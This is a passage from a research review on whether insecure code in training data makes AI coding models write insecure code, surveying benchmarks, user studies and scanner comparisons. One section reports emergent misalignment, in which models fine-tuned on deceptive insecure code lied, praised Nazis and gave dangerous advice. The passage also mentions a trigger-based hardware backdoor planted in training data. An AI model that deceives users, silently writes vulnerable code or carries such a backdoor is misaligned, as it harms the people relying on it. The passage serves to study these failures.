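Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, also trained a model with and without the code that a scanner flagged. Their scanner, Bandit, flagged about 6% of 113,811 Python functions. That is several times the share that Semgrep flagged for security, partly because the two tools define security problems differently. For example, Bandit flags web requests without a time limit, which Semgrep classes as poor practice.

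The two resulting models each answered five prompts. Both produced non-working code for three of them, and both wrote secure code for loading data from a file. The only informative comparison came from the fifth prompt, which asked for a function that checks whether a username exists in a database. The model trained on everything pasted the name into the query, while the model trained on filtered data used placeholders. However, the second model's code repeated the same condition many times and needed repair. Xia and Alalfi call this "weak but supporting evidence". The difference is in the expected direction, but a single pair of answers could easily differ by chance.

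In *Bridging Generation and Training*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 papers on the quality of generated code and of training data. They conclude that few studies vary one property of the data while holding the model and the way people use it constant. Ten of the papers connect vulnerable training examples to insecure output, in very different ways. One examined a large body of code and found 19,944 files whose later versions fix known vulnerabilities. A model trained on that code could therefore have seen the vulnerable versions, but the study doesn't show what the model would then write. Another found that GitHub Copilot reproduced vulnerable patterns more often than the corrected ones, but the researchers had no access to Copilot's training data. A third planted malicious hardware designs in a training set and found that the model reproduced them when a trigger appeared,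 which demonstrates cause and effect for a deliberate attack.

There is even less evidence on other secondary objectives. He et al. counted 101 reported links between a flaw in training data and a flaw in output. Of these, 61 concern correctness and only six concern robustness, maintainability or readability. Several rest on the researchers' explanation of what they saw. In a study of speed, for example, programs from the most efficient open model took 2.59 times as long to run as the reference solutions. The researchers suggested that this was because fast solutions are rare in training data, but they did not test the explanation by changing the data.

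In one comparison with human code, however, people judged the generated code at least as good at handling unusual input in 94.2% of cases. The researchers suggest that the model learned to check input from its training data. This explanation is also untested, but if it is right, models can learn good practices as well as bad ones by imitation.

### When insecure examples teach more than insecurity

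Insecure examples can also change how a model behaves outside coding. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a vulnerability. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

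The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected after seeing interesting behavior, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*). *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for code.

Betley and colleagues used two controls to find out what caused the misalignment. They fine-tuned one model on secure code and another on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. Neither became misaligned on the test questions. So the insecure code alone could not be the cause, and the misalignment seemed to depend on the apparent reason for writing the code.

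Later work has weakened the evidence from the teaching control. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the same teaching examples. The model still looked normal on the original questions, but it showed significant misalignment when a question mentioned an educational purpose, as the training requests had. The stated reason for the insecure code therefore seems to have limited where the bad behavior appeared without removing it.

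Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the effect in 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and counted the model as misaligned only if the insecure-code copy gave significantly worse answers. They ran the test twice with different random starting points. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, met the standard both times. Three others met it once. GPT-4o, which they also tested, showed the effect clearly.

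The researchers also examined the models at intervals during training. On average, the affected models had acquired 93% of their eventual skill at writing insecure code before the wider misalignment appeared. In most of these cases, stopping training early would have prevented the misalignment, but the model would still have written insecure code. A model can therefore learn to write insecure code without becoming hostile or dishonest in general, and this apparently happened in most of the open models.

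### Deliberate insecurity and ordinary neglect

Every answer in Betley and colleagues' insecure code dataset is vulnerable, whereas real programmers get some security decisions right. The code is also presented as an assistant's reply to someone who asked for help, so leaving out a warning looks more like deception than an oversight in a public repository would. Schreiber and Goldstein found that GPT-4o changed most on a test of deception, where its misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points.

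Author inference, described in the previous section, is one explanation of why this might matter. Suppose that ordinary programmers choose the insecure form 70% of the time and a saboteur always chooses it. The saboteur is then (1/0.7)¹⁰, or about 35, times as likely as an ordinary programmer to give ten insecure answers in a row, while one secure answer would rule the saboteur out. Someone preparing examples for a security class would also write insecure code every time, so if the request mentions teaching, the answers are much weaker evidence of sabotage. Fine-tuning favors changes inside the model that make the examples more probable, although it does not literally perform this calculation.

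Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found some support for this in GPT-4o. They identified a direction in the model's internal activity that is strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this direction to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activity reduced them. They suggest that the model learned many characters in its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites later work with a compatible account, in which general misalignment is a more stable solution for training to find than misalignment limited to one narrow task.

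The share of insecure answers matters too, but again it has to be measured among examples that resemble the situation being tested. Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code in sets of 6,000 examples, and found mild misalignment when 75% of the code was insecure. Dubiński and colleagues instead mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation. On the usual questions, misaligned answers from GPT-4o stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles a coding task, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, and some misalignment remained at 5% insecure code.

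Adding conversation reduced the share of insecure code in the whole set, but the coding examples from the original set were still all insecure. The model could therefore learn to behave well in conversation and badly in anything that looked like code. Adding secure code, as Wang and colleagues did, lowers the share of coding examples that are insecure. But they did not report a test with code-like questions, so models trained on their mixtures may also have some misalignment that went undetected.

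*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) reports that no mixture with at least 10% correct code affected GPT-4o's moral answers. This would make the effect even easier to dilute, but the paper contradicts itself on how much harm small amounts of incorrect data do, so it adds little evidence.

Wang and colleagues also ran the closest test of ordinary neglect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written for real projects, and compared it with a model fine-tuned on secure functions from the same source. After they excluded models that had become incoherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. The internal direction associated with bad characters was also not very active. This suggests that vulnerable code people write carelessly does not have the same effect as the deliberately insecure set.

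The evidence is not conclusive, because fine-tuning on any human-written text, even harmless code, quickly made the models somewhat incoherent. Excluding the incoherent models probably left mainly those with little training on the vulnerable functions. These may not have been trained for long enough to become misaligned, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment tends to appear late in training. Wang and colleagues accept that human data might still cause emergent misalignment, especially if it is more clearly malicious. For now, the research supports keeping deliberately harmful answers out of fine-tuning data, but offers little evidence that ordinary insecure code makes models malicious.

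Conversely, training on text other than code may make a model's code less secure. *SoK* (2025) describes an experiment that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder on online comments containing no code. The models' programs then worked as well as before or better, but had more vulnerabilities. Toxic comments raised the vulnerability rate by 34% in relative terms, more than twice the increase from harmless ones. If this holds up, a model can lose some of its tendency to write secure code through training that has nothing to do with programming, which would be decay in the strict sense. But the programs were solutions to HumanEval problems, which seldom involve security decisions, so the experiment needs to be repeated on tasks that do.

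## Tests of released models, by default and when asked for security

Developers rarely publish the training data of released models, so tests cannot show whether a model copied, worsened or reduced the neglect of security in its data. The tests do show how secure a model's code will be for the programmers who use it, and tests of successive releases show whether that security is improving.

In 2021 Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios, each with an opportunity to introduce one of 18 kinds of weakness. They searched the resulting programs for patterns typical of those weaknesses and judged about 40% vulnerable, according to the summary in *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026). The figure is now mainly of historical interest because it describes one early product in scenarios the researchers chose for their risk.

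Many benchmarks that followed also relied on static analyzers, which can raise false alarms and cannot confirm that an attack would work. Newer benchmarks run a functional test and an attack on the same program. Suppose a model writes this function to record logins:

```python
def record_login(username):
    logger.info("User: " + username)
```

The functional test calls the function with `alice` and checks that the log contains `User: alice`. The security test uses a name containing a line break, such as `alice\nUser: admin`, and checks that the log has gained only one line. The function passes the first test but fails the second, because the log now has an entry for an administrator who never logged in. It would pass both if it removed line breaks from the name before logging it.

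Cannavale and colleagues treat the security gaps they measured through attacks as lower bounds, because a successful attack confirms that a flaw exists but a failed attack does not rule it out.

### Twelve models from three families

Cannavale and colleagues tested four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on the 119 tasks of CWEval, which cover five programming languages. They had each model write ten programs per task at a temperature of 0.8, 14,280 in all, and counted a task as solved if at least one of the ten passed. The prompts did not mention security. The functional rates below are the joint pass rate plus the gap that they report.

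| Newest version tested | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Security gap | Change in gap since the oldest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.5% | 81.5% | 10.0 points | −21.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.7% | 75% | 17.7 points | −12.9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | about 89% | about 64% | 25.2 points | −1.9 points (not significant) |

The last column comes from a statistical model that compares versions on the same tasks. The paper's summary describes the improvement in GPT and Claude as marginal, at about 5 points, which is roughly the average per release, but the improvements add up. If the gap started at about 32 points, as the table implies, OpenAI's models closed two thirds of it in the 20 months between GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Functional rates were already high and changed little, so most of the narrowing came from more secure code.

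These scores are based on ten chances for each model, so a developer who accepts the first answer would probably see a wider gap. But the researchers turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning to make it comparable with the older models, and it might have done better with reasoning on.

The Llama models show no clear trend. The joint pass rate dropped at version 3.3 and then recovered, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The last version, Llama 4 Scout, also differs in size from the three before it, which all had 70 billion parameters.

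Each family's average combines very different results for individual weaknesses. The next table gives the share of working programs that were insecure, for the oldest and newest version in each family.

| Weakness | GPT | Claude Sonnet | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log injection (CWE-117) | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) | 100% → 98% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
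| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 100% → 0% or 18% | 99% → 44% | 100% → 100% |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Slow text search (CWE-1333) | 0% → 75% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

In path traversal, a file name supplied by a user leads the program outside the folder it should stay in. In cross-site scripting, a web page displays a visitor's text in a way that makes other people's browsers run it as code. Results for both improved greatly in GPT and Claude but not at all in Llama. For GPT-5.2 on path traversal, the paper's chart shows 0% but its text gives 18%.

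The two weaknesses that never improved, log injection and response splitting, have nearly the same cause. In both, the program writes a user's line breaks into its output. In response splitting, they go into the headers of a web response and let an attacker add headers. The models may therefore lack a single habit, removing line breaks from text. Cannavale and colleagues blame insecure idioms in the training data. Imitation would produce this result if hardly any programmers clean what they log, but the researchers did not measure how many do.

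The paper attributes the increase in out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory beyond the end of its data, to newer models writing more elaborate C and C++ code. A change in code design can shift these rates a lot because the test has only 119 tasks for 31 weaknesses, an average of fewer than four per weakness, spread over five languages. Most of the rates in the paper's chart are exactly 0% or 100%, as we would expect if each depended on one or two decisions that the model makes the same way every time. The jump from 0% to 100% is real for those tasks, but it is weak evidence that newer models handle memory worse in general.

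### The longest series

Veracode, a company that sells a static analyzer, has tested more than 100 models with it since 2025. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four weaknesses. In each task, a model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do. The comment doesn't mention security, and the function can be written securely or insecurely. The model passes if the analyzer finds no known vulnerability.

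Veracode reports no functional tests, so its pass rate measures only security and could include functions that are secure because they do very little. It does report that nearly all the code is syntactically correct, and contrasts this with the security results as if it showed that the code works, but syntactically correct code can still do the wrong thing.

| Security pass rate | July 2025 | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
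|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 55% | 55% | 56% | 62% |
| SQL injection | – | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Weak cryptography | – | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

The 2025 column comes from the announcement of Veracode's first report, and the July 2026 column comes from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). The October figures come from *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026), a software blogger's analysis of Veracode's October 29 update.

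Although the average score rose suddenly after a year without progress, the best available model has barely improved on this test in a year, and the rest of the field has moved closer to it. Veracode (2025) reported scores of 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5 in October 2025. In July 2026 GPT-5.5 led with 68%, and in October Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place with 73%. The October press release from Veracode (2026) calls 68% the previous high, but Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) had given 72% for the previous year's leader. The new record is one point above that, a gain of less than one task in 80.

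Vonk points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so newer, stronger models may also account for some of the rise in the average, even if no one family improved.

Vonk also noticed that the October figures are inconsistent. The 18 models' scores average about 62%, but the rates for the four weaknesses average only 50.4%. The earlier reports have the same problem. With equal numbers of tasks for each weakness, the overall average should be 49% in both the spring and July reports, but the reported averages are 55% and 56%.

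The July report gives an average of 51% for models specialized in coding and 52% for general-purpose models. No mixture of the two groups can average 56%, so the headline figure must cover a different set of models from the breakdown. An average of 56% would fit the 11 newest models. Six of them scored between 50% and 53%, according to Veracode. GPT-5.5 scored 68%, and GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 each scored 62%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*. The breakdown may also include older models, in which case the rates for each weakness would hardly change even if the newest models had improved a lot.

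The leaders' scores support this explanation. If the October test still had 20 tasks for each weakness, Claude Opus 5.5 would need to pass at least about 18 of the 40 harder tasks, on cross-site scripting and log injection, to score 73% overall. That is 45% of them, even if it passed every task on SQL injection and cryptography. At the published average pass rates, a model would pass only about 6 of those 40.

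This calculation suggests that the best models have made considerable progress on at least one of the two hard weaknesses, although Veracode and Vonk both conclude that models have improved mostly on the easy part of the problem. That progress was probably on cross-site scripting, which GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 already avoided in Cannavale and colleagues' tests. A model that failed only the log injection tasks would score 75%, just above the best scores so far.

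One of Veracode's explanations for why security lags is that preventing cross-site scripting and log injection requires a model to follow a user's text through a whole application, which is hard even for people. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of Veracode, makes a similar argument, reported by Vonk, that a model has to know which inputs come from users and where they go. This is plausible for large programs, but the tests don't seem to require that kind of tracing. Each Veracode task involves completing one function, and in the CWEval failures that Cannavale and colleagues inspected, the model joined a username directly to a log message. The precaution would have taken one extra step in the code the model was already writing. The low base rate of that precaution in training data explains this failure better than an inability to trace data.

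Another explanation is that models reproduce the patterns they see most often, and that public code contains far more SQL queries with values pasted into them than queries with placeholders. This fits the theory of imitation but not Veracode's own results, in which models passed more than 80% of the SQL injection tasks. Either placeholders are more common in the relevant training data than Veracode assumes, or models use them more often than the programmers they learned from. The second possibility would be evidence against decay, but to tell which is right, someone would have to count both kinds of query in the training data.

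Models passed 29% of the Java tasks in spring 2026, compared with 57% to 62% in the other three languages. They did worse in Java even on weaknesses they usually avoid, such as SQL injection. Veracode hypothesizes that models learned from millions of lines of old Java in public repositories, written before modern security frameworks. If so, the same model has learned different habits in different languages, which would fit the idea that models reproduce how common insecure code is in the training data for each situation. Testing the hypothesis would require comparing old and new Java code in training.

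### Recent models in real projects

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on Ilya Kabanov's study of four models from 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Checkmarx, which sells application security products, funded the study and said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

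Kabanov used 200 tasks from two benchmarks. CyberSecEval tests short pieces of code. In SusVibes, from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents add features to real projects at places where a vulnerability once existed. The models produced working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of all tasks resulted in code that both worked and avoided the weakness being tested.

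CyberSecEval tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, and the earlier generation produced working code only 44% to 61% of the time. Lagonsin gives no joint pass rate for that generation, so the gap could have widened even while users received more programs that were both working and secure, as in the invented example of a model that goes from 80 working programs to 95.

The low joint rate also partly reflects how SusVibes chose its tasks. Each one recreates a situation in which a real project contained a vulnerability, so the original human-written code would have failed every security test. The benchmark leaves out situations that people handled well, so a model that passes a third of these tests could be more or less careful than the average programmer. The score is still useful for comparing models, and it shows that working code from the newest models is often insecure in places where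 people have made the same mistakes.

### Why the results disagree

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4 on one security test and better on another. Veracode found that the pass rate fell from 53% to 50%, while Cannavale and colleagues found that the security gap narrowed by about 7 points. The two tests covered different weaknesses, which may be enough to explain the different results. In Cannavale and colleagues' chart of 12 weaknesses, the rates for the two models differ only for path traversal, where the share of insecure programs fell from 92% to 44%. Veracode has no path traversal tasks, so it could not have detected that improvement. Its 3-point drop amounts to two or three tasks out of 80.

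The number of attempts also affects the score. If a new model writes a secure program one time in five on a task where its predecessor never did, its joint pass rate on that task rises by 20 points with one attempt, but by 89 points with ten. Scores based on ten attempts are therefore more sensitive to a model's first improvements in security.

Different analyzers can score the same programs very differently. Blain and Noiseux compared their own tool, COBALT, with six other static analyzers, using 250 programs from five models. COBALT flagged 162 of the programs (65%). Of the other six tools, the researchers ran only Semgrep and Bandit on all 250 programs, and together these flagged 19 (8%). For 90 of the programs, COBALT used a mathematical solver called Z3 to find a specific input that would cause the fault, but CodeQL flagged none of those 90.

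Blain and Noiseux, whose company makes COBALT, conclude that the other tools miss nearly all of the serious flaws. But the solver does not prove that an attacker could exploit these flaws. In a typical case, a C program reserves memory for `n` whole numbers with `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`. The solver finds a value of `n`, just over a billion, that makes the product too large for 32-bit arithmetic, so the program would reserve far too little memory. It does not show that an attacker could supply that value, and on an ordinary 64-bit computer, C does this multiplication in 64 bits, where the same value causes no overflow.

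The researchers triggered faults in six of seven selected examples, so some of the flaws are real, but the true rate probably lies between 8% and 65%. Their larger test, in which COBALT flagged 55.8% of 3,500 programs from seven models, has the same uncertainty. COBALT flagged 87% of the integer arithmetic programs and 67% of the memory allocation programs, but only 25% of the cryptography programs.

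### Asking for secure code

The prompts in the tests described so far didn't mention security, and most people's prompts presumably don't either. If models have learned to write secure code but do so only when the situation seems to call for it, asking for security should help. Cannavale and colleagues cite an early study by Khoury and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT often wrote insecure code unless the prompt explicitly constrained it.

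Blain and Noiseux repeated 50 of their prompts with an added instruction to follow security best practices, guard against integer overflow and write code fit for production. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%.

| Model | Vulnerable by default | Vulnerable when asked for security |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% |
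| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% |
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% |

The total difference is ten programs out of 250. With 50 programs per model, Llama's two-point difference is a single program. Handling of passwords and cryptography improved a little, but memory allocation hardly improved, even though the instruction mentioned overflow. Either the models failed to follow that part of the instruction, or they reasonably omitted a guard as unnecessary on a 64-bit computer.

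Blain and Noiseux also ran every model at a temperature of zero, where an instruction has a visible effect only if it makes the safe form the most likely one. The same instruction might have had a larger effect at a higher temperature.

However, Kabanov's results for newer models are similar. Lagonsin reports that a simple instruction to follow security best practices raised results by only 1 to 8 percentage points on tasks in real projects. Nearby code seems to have much more influence. When Sun and colleagues varied whether similar code in a project contained the necessary precaution, the share of secure solutions changed by 35 points on average. The tasks differed, but the contrast is consistent with a model that copies specific patterns more readily than it works out what a general request implies.

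The students in Naiakshina and colleagues' password experiments also responded more strongly to a request for security, but that request named the exact property the researchers would check. A model told to "follow best practice" has to identify the danger, choose a precaution and put it in the right place.

Kabanov got much larger gains by making some of those steps explicit. When a model first had to write a threat model, a list of what an attacker might try and how to prevent it, the joint pass rate rose to between 43% and 49%. Adding a security review after the code was written raised it to between 47% and 56%, which still left about half of the tasks without a secure, working solution. The two steps together used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

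### Recognizing a flaw and avoiding it

These gains are good evidence that models often have knowledge they do not use. The model itself wrote the threat model and the review, so any improvement they brought must have depended on something it had already learned. Lagonsin also describes cases where a model wrote down the exact defense a task needed and then produced code without it. This supports DualGauge's conclusion that models know how to write secure code but apply the knowledge inconsistently, and it is stronger evidence than DualGauge's own argument from longer reasoning.

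Blain and Noiseux showed each model its own vulnerable programs and asked it to review them for security. The models identified 70 of 89 as vulnerable, or 78.7%. Mistral Large identified all 17 of its programs, and GPT-4o identified 12 of 18. Every program had a flaw that COBALT classified as proven, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Without a comparison set of secure programs, we cannot tell how much of the 78.7% came from recognizing the flaws and how much from a tendency to report problems when asked for them.

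Blain and Noiseux contrast the 78.7% with the 55.8% of programs that were vulnerable by default, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The first comes from five models on a small set of prompts and counts only vulnerable programs, while the second comes from a larger test with a partly different set of models. The more important finding is that models can often point out a weakness in code they have just written.

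Models may be less likely to detect vulnerabilities without being asked. According to Cannavale and colleagues' summary, a study by Sajadi and colleagues found that models answering programming questions detected vulnerabilities in only 12.5% to 40% of cases. *Broken by Default* tested different models and vulnerabilities, so the request for a review may not account for the whole difference.

The evidence on reasoning is mixed. In July 2026, Veracode found an average pass rate of 56% for models that reason before answering and 51% for those that do not. GPT-5 with extended reasoning reached 70% to 72%, and Veracode suggests that its reasoning acts as an internal code review. However, models that reason also differ from the others in age and training. Kabanov changed only the instruction, asking the same models to reason harder, and found no improvement in security and half as many working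 solutions. More reasoning probably helps when the model reasons about possible attacks, as in the threat model, and helps less when it reasons about making the feature work.

A model that knew which of its programs were insecure could at least warn the developer. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. Each model wrote 20 programs for each of 100 risky Python tasks at each of six temperatures, making 36,000 programs in all. One way the researchers measured confidence was to ask the model afterwards for the probability that its program was secure. They then ran functional tests and attacks, and calculated the average amount by which confidence exceeded the results:

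$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i),$$

where p is the model's confidence in a program and y is 1 if the program is secure and 0 if it is not. A model that gives every program 90% when 60% are secure is overconfident by 30 points.

Siddiq and colleagues found that all three models were often overconfident. The models' estimates of whether their code worked were even less accurate than their estimates of whether it was secure, so the problem is not limited to security.

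Part of the overconfidence about security may come from how the researchers phrased the question. They told the model to assume that its program passed the functional tests, but then counted every program that failed those tests as insecure. Suppose 70 of 100 programs work and are secure, and the other 30 do not work. A model that correctly predicts that all its working programs are secure will answer 100% each time, and the formula will score it as overconfident by 30 points. When the researchers checked security only for programs that worked, calibration improved on the self-contained tasks, as this explanation predicts, but got worse in larger projects.

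The researchers also used low confidence to choose which programs a model should try to repair. This removed few vulnerabilities and often broke working code. The models rarely replaced an insecure function with a different one, for example by switching from Python's `pickle` format, which can run an attacker's code when a program loads a file, to the safer JSON. Such a repair can change what input the program accepts, so preserving the program's function can mean leaving the insecure call in place. Explicitly authorizing changes to a program's structure, or showing the model secure examples, had limited benefit.

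These three models are older or smaller than the ones Kabanov tested, as are most of the models in Blain and Noiseux's experiments. Current models may therefore be better at repairing code than these results suggest. In Kabanov's tests, a review step raised the share of programs that were both working and secure, which suggests that newer models can fix at least some of the weaknesses in their own code without breaking it.

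## Programmers using assistants, and the code they publish

An insecure suggestion does no harm if the programmer notices the flaw and rejects it. Programmers also write insecure code without help, so the useful comparison is between what they write with an assistant and what they write alone. Two 2022 experiments with early versions of Codex made this comparison, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

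Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for five short tasks. Everyone could search the web, and 33 of the 47 could also query an assistant.

| Task | Secure answers with assistant | Secure answers without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
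| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

Across all five tasks combined, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, after adjusting for experience. With so few participants, this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The database result is uncertain because the paper gives two different figures for people without the assistant. In the text, 36% of assisted answers allowed SQL injection, against 7% of unassisted answers, but in the results table the unassisted figure is 21%, or three people out of 14. If 21% is correct, the difference could easily be due to chance.

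On the signing task, for example, the assistant gave one participant insecure code that worked apart from a missing import. The participant used the error message to identify the missing library, wrote tests to check that the code worked, and submitted it, still insecure, when they passed. On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did.

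Participants could also change the assistant's temperature. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed it gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who didn't, and secure answers came from higher temperatures on average. This fits the prediction that a low temperature suppresses a safe form that most authors don't use. But the participants who changed the temperature may have been more careful to begin with.

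In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list program in C. Half of them received suggestions from Codex as they typed. Three researchers then read all the code for flaws. The team tested whether the assisted group's rate of severe bugs per line was at most 10% above the other group's. The data supported this for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result was borderline for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

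Among functions that passed the tests, the assisted students had up to 22% fewer severe bugs per line than the unassisted students, but slightly more per function (2.24 against 2.14). They also completed more of these functions (124 against 84), so they produced a higher total number of severe bugs.

Sandoval and colleagues traced each bug in the assisted group's code to its origin. Suggestions supplied about 34% of the code and 36% of the bugs, while the students typed 60% of the code and 63% of the bugs. Codex therefore made mistakes at about the same rate as the students, as we would expect from a model that reproduces ordinary habits. The researchers also followed one memory error in detail. In 17 of 24 files, it appeared first in a suggestion. In five of the other seven, the student wrote it first and Codex later suggested it too.

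### Why the two experiments disagree

*Lost at C* found no clear harm from using an assistant, and Perry and colleagues found none in their one C task, so the two studies hardly disagree about C. The students in *Lost at C* averaged about two severe bugs per function without help, so they had few good habits for an assistant to displace.

Encryption and file handling are different because secure solutions are available in documentation and on the web. Perry and colleagues observed that people who solved the folder task securely either already knew the precaution or found it while searching, and that people with an assistant may have searched less. In Naiakshina and colleagues' password study, every student who stored passwords securely had copied code from elsewhere. An assistant can therefore make security worse if it replaces a search that would have found a more secure solution.

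The studies also used different measures. Perry and colleagues measured the share of answers that were secure, while *Lost at C* counted bugs per line. An assistant can lower the number of bugs per line by adding many harmless lines, without making any program safer.

A newer experiment, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), had 44 professional developers work both with and without Copilot. More of them produced working code with Copilot on a task involving OAuth, a standard way of giving one service limited access to an account on another. Nobody produced a fully secure solution in either condition. Copilot therefore apparently widened the gap between how often code worked and how often it was also secure. But the experiment cannot show whether Copilot makes security worse, because no solution written without it was fully secure either. *From Preventive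 to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, found that assistants left out security measures unless the engineers asked for them.

### Putting Copilot where a programmer once went wrong

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, more directly compared Copilot's code with the kind of human code it learned from. They took 153 vulnerabilities from real C and C++ projects, each of which a developer later fixed in one place in one file. They deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them, then let Copilot continue.

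Copilot wrote the original flaw in 51 cases (33.3%) and the later fix in 39 (25.5%). In the other 63 (41.2%) it wrote different code, which the researchers did not assess for security.

Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, but their study design cannot support this. Like the SusVibes benchmark, the study includes only places where people had made mistakes, and another programmer starting from the same files would probably have avoided some of them. In the 90 cases where Copilot's code matched either the flawed code or the fixed code, 57% had the flaw. Comparing that rate with human performance would require giving the same files to other programmers.

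Copilot did better on newer vulnerabilities, writing the fix 15.7% of the time for those published in 2017 and 40.6% for those published in 2019. The share of its outputs with the original flaw stayed between 31% and 35%. Copilot's training data may have included some of these files, in their flawed or fixed versions. Asare and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the results, because GitHub reported that Copilot copies long passages from its training data only about 1% of the time. But that figure describes ordinary use, and a prompt taken from a public project seems much more likely to elicit a copy.

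The results also varied by type of flaw. Copilot wrote the fixed code more often than the flawed code for integer overflows and null pointers, but for missing input validation, every output that matched either version had the flaw. A missing check leaves no visible gap in the code, so continuing without it looks normal.

### What people published

In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) studied AI-generated code that developers had kept. They searched GitHub for Python and JavaScript files whose developers said an AI tool had written them, and found 733, nearly all from Copilot. They ran two static analyzers on each file and removed false alarms by hand, which left security weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python files and 24.2% of the JavaScript files.

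Code with these flaws therefore does get published. The study did not compare the files with human-written ones, so it cannot show whether assistance made flaws more common. It also counted files with at least one flaw, which longer files are more likely to have, and the median length was 74 lines. Most of the projects were small and had few users, and developers who credit Copilot in a comment may not be typical. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a figure of 12.1% from a scan of 7,703 files attributed to AI, but does not make clear whether this covers all the files or only the Python ones.

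Copilot Chat fixed 19.3% of the flaws when the researchers used its ordinary fix command, and up to 55.5% when they also gave it the analyzer's warnings.

### Tracing a vulnerability to an AI tool

Since May 2025, Vibe Security Radar, a project of a Georgia Tech laboratory, has tracked publicly disclosed vulnerabilities that came from AI-written code. Its name refers to "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and largely accept the code a model writes. For each security advisory, the system looks for the commit (a saved set of changes) that fixed the flaw. It then uses `git blame`, which shows which commit last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the flaw. If that commit carries an AI tool's signature, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author, a language model checks whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

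One case on Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* comes from OpenClaw, an open-source project. Its connection to a chat service was supposed to accept messages only from approved users, but it also accepted any sender whose display name matched an approved user's ID. Anyone can change their display name, so an attacker could easily get in, and a functional test with honest users would not have revealed the flaw.

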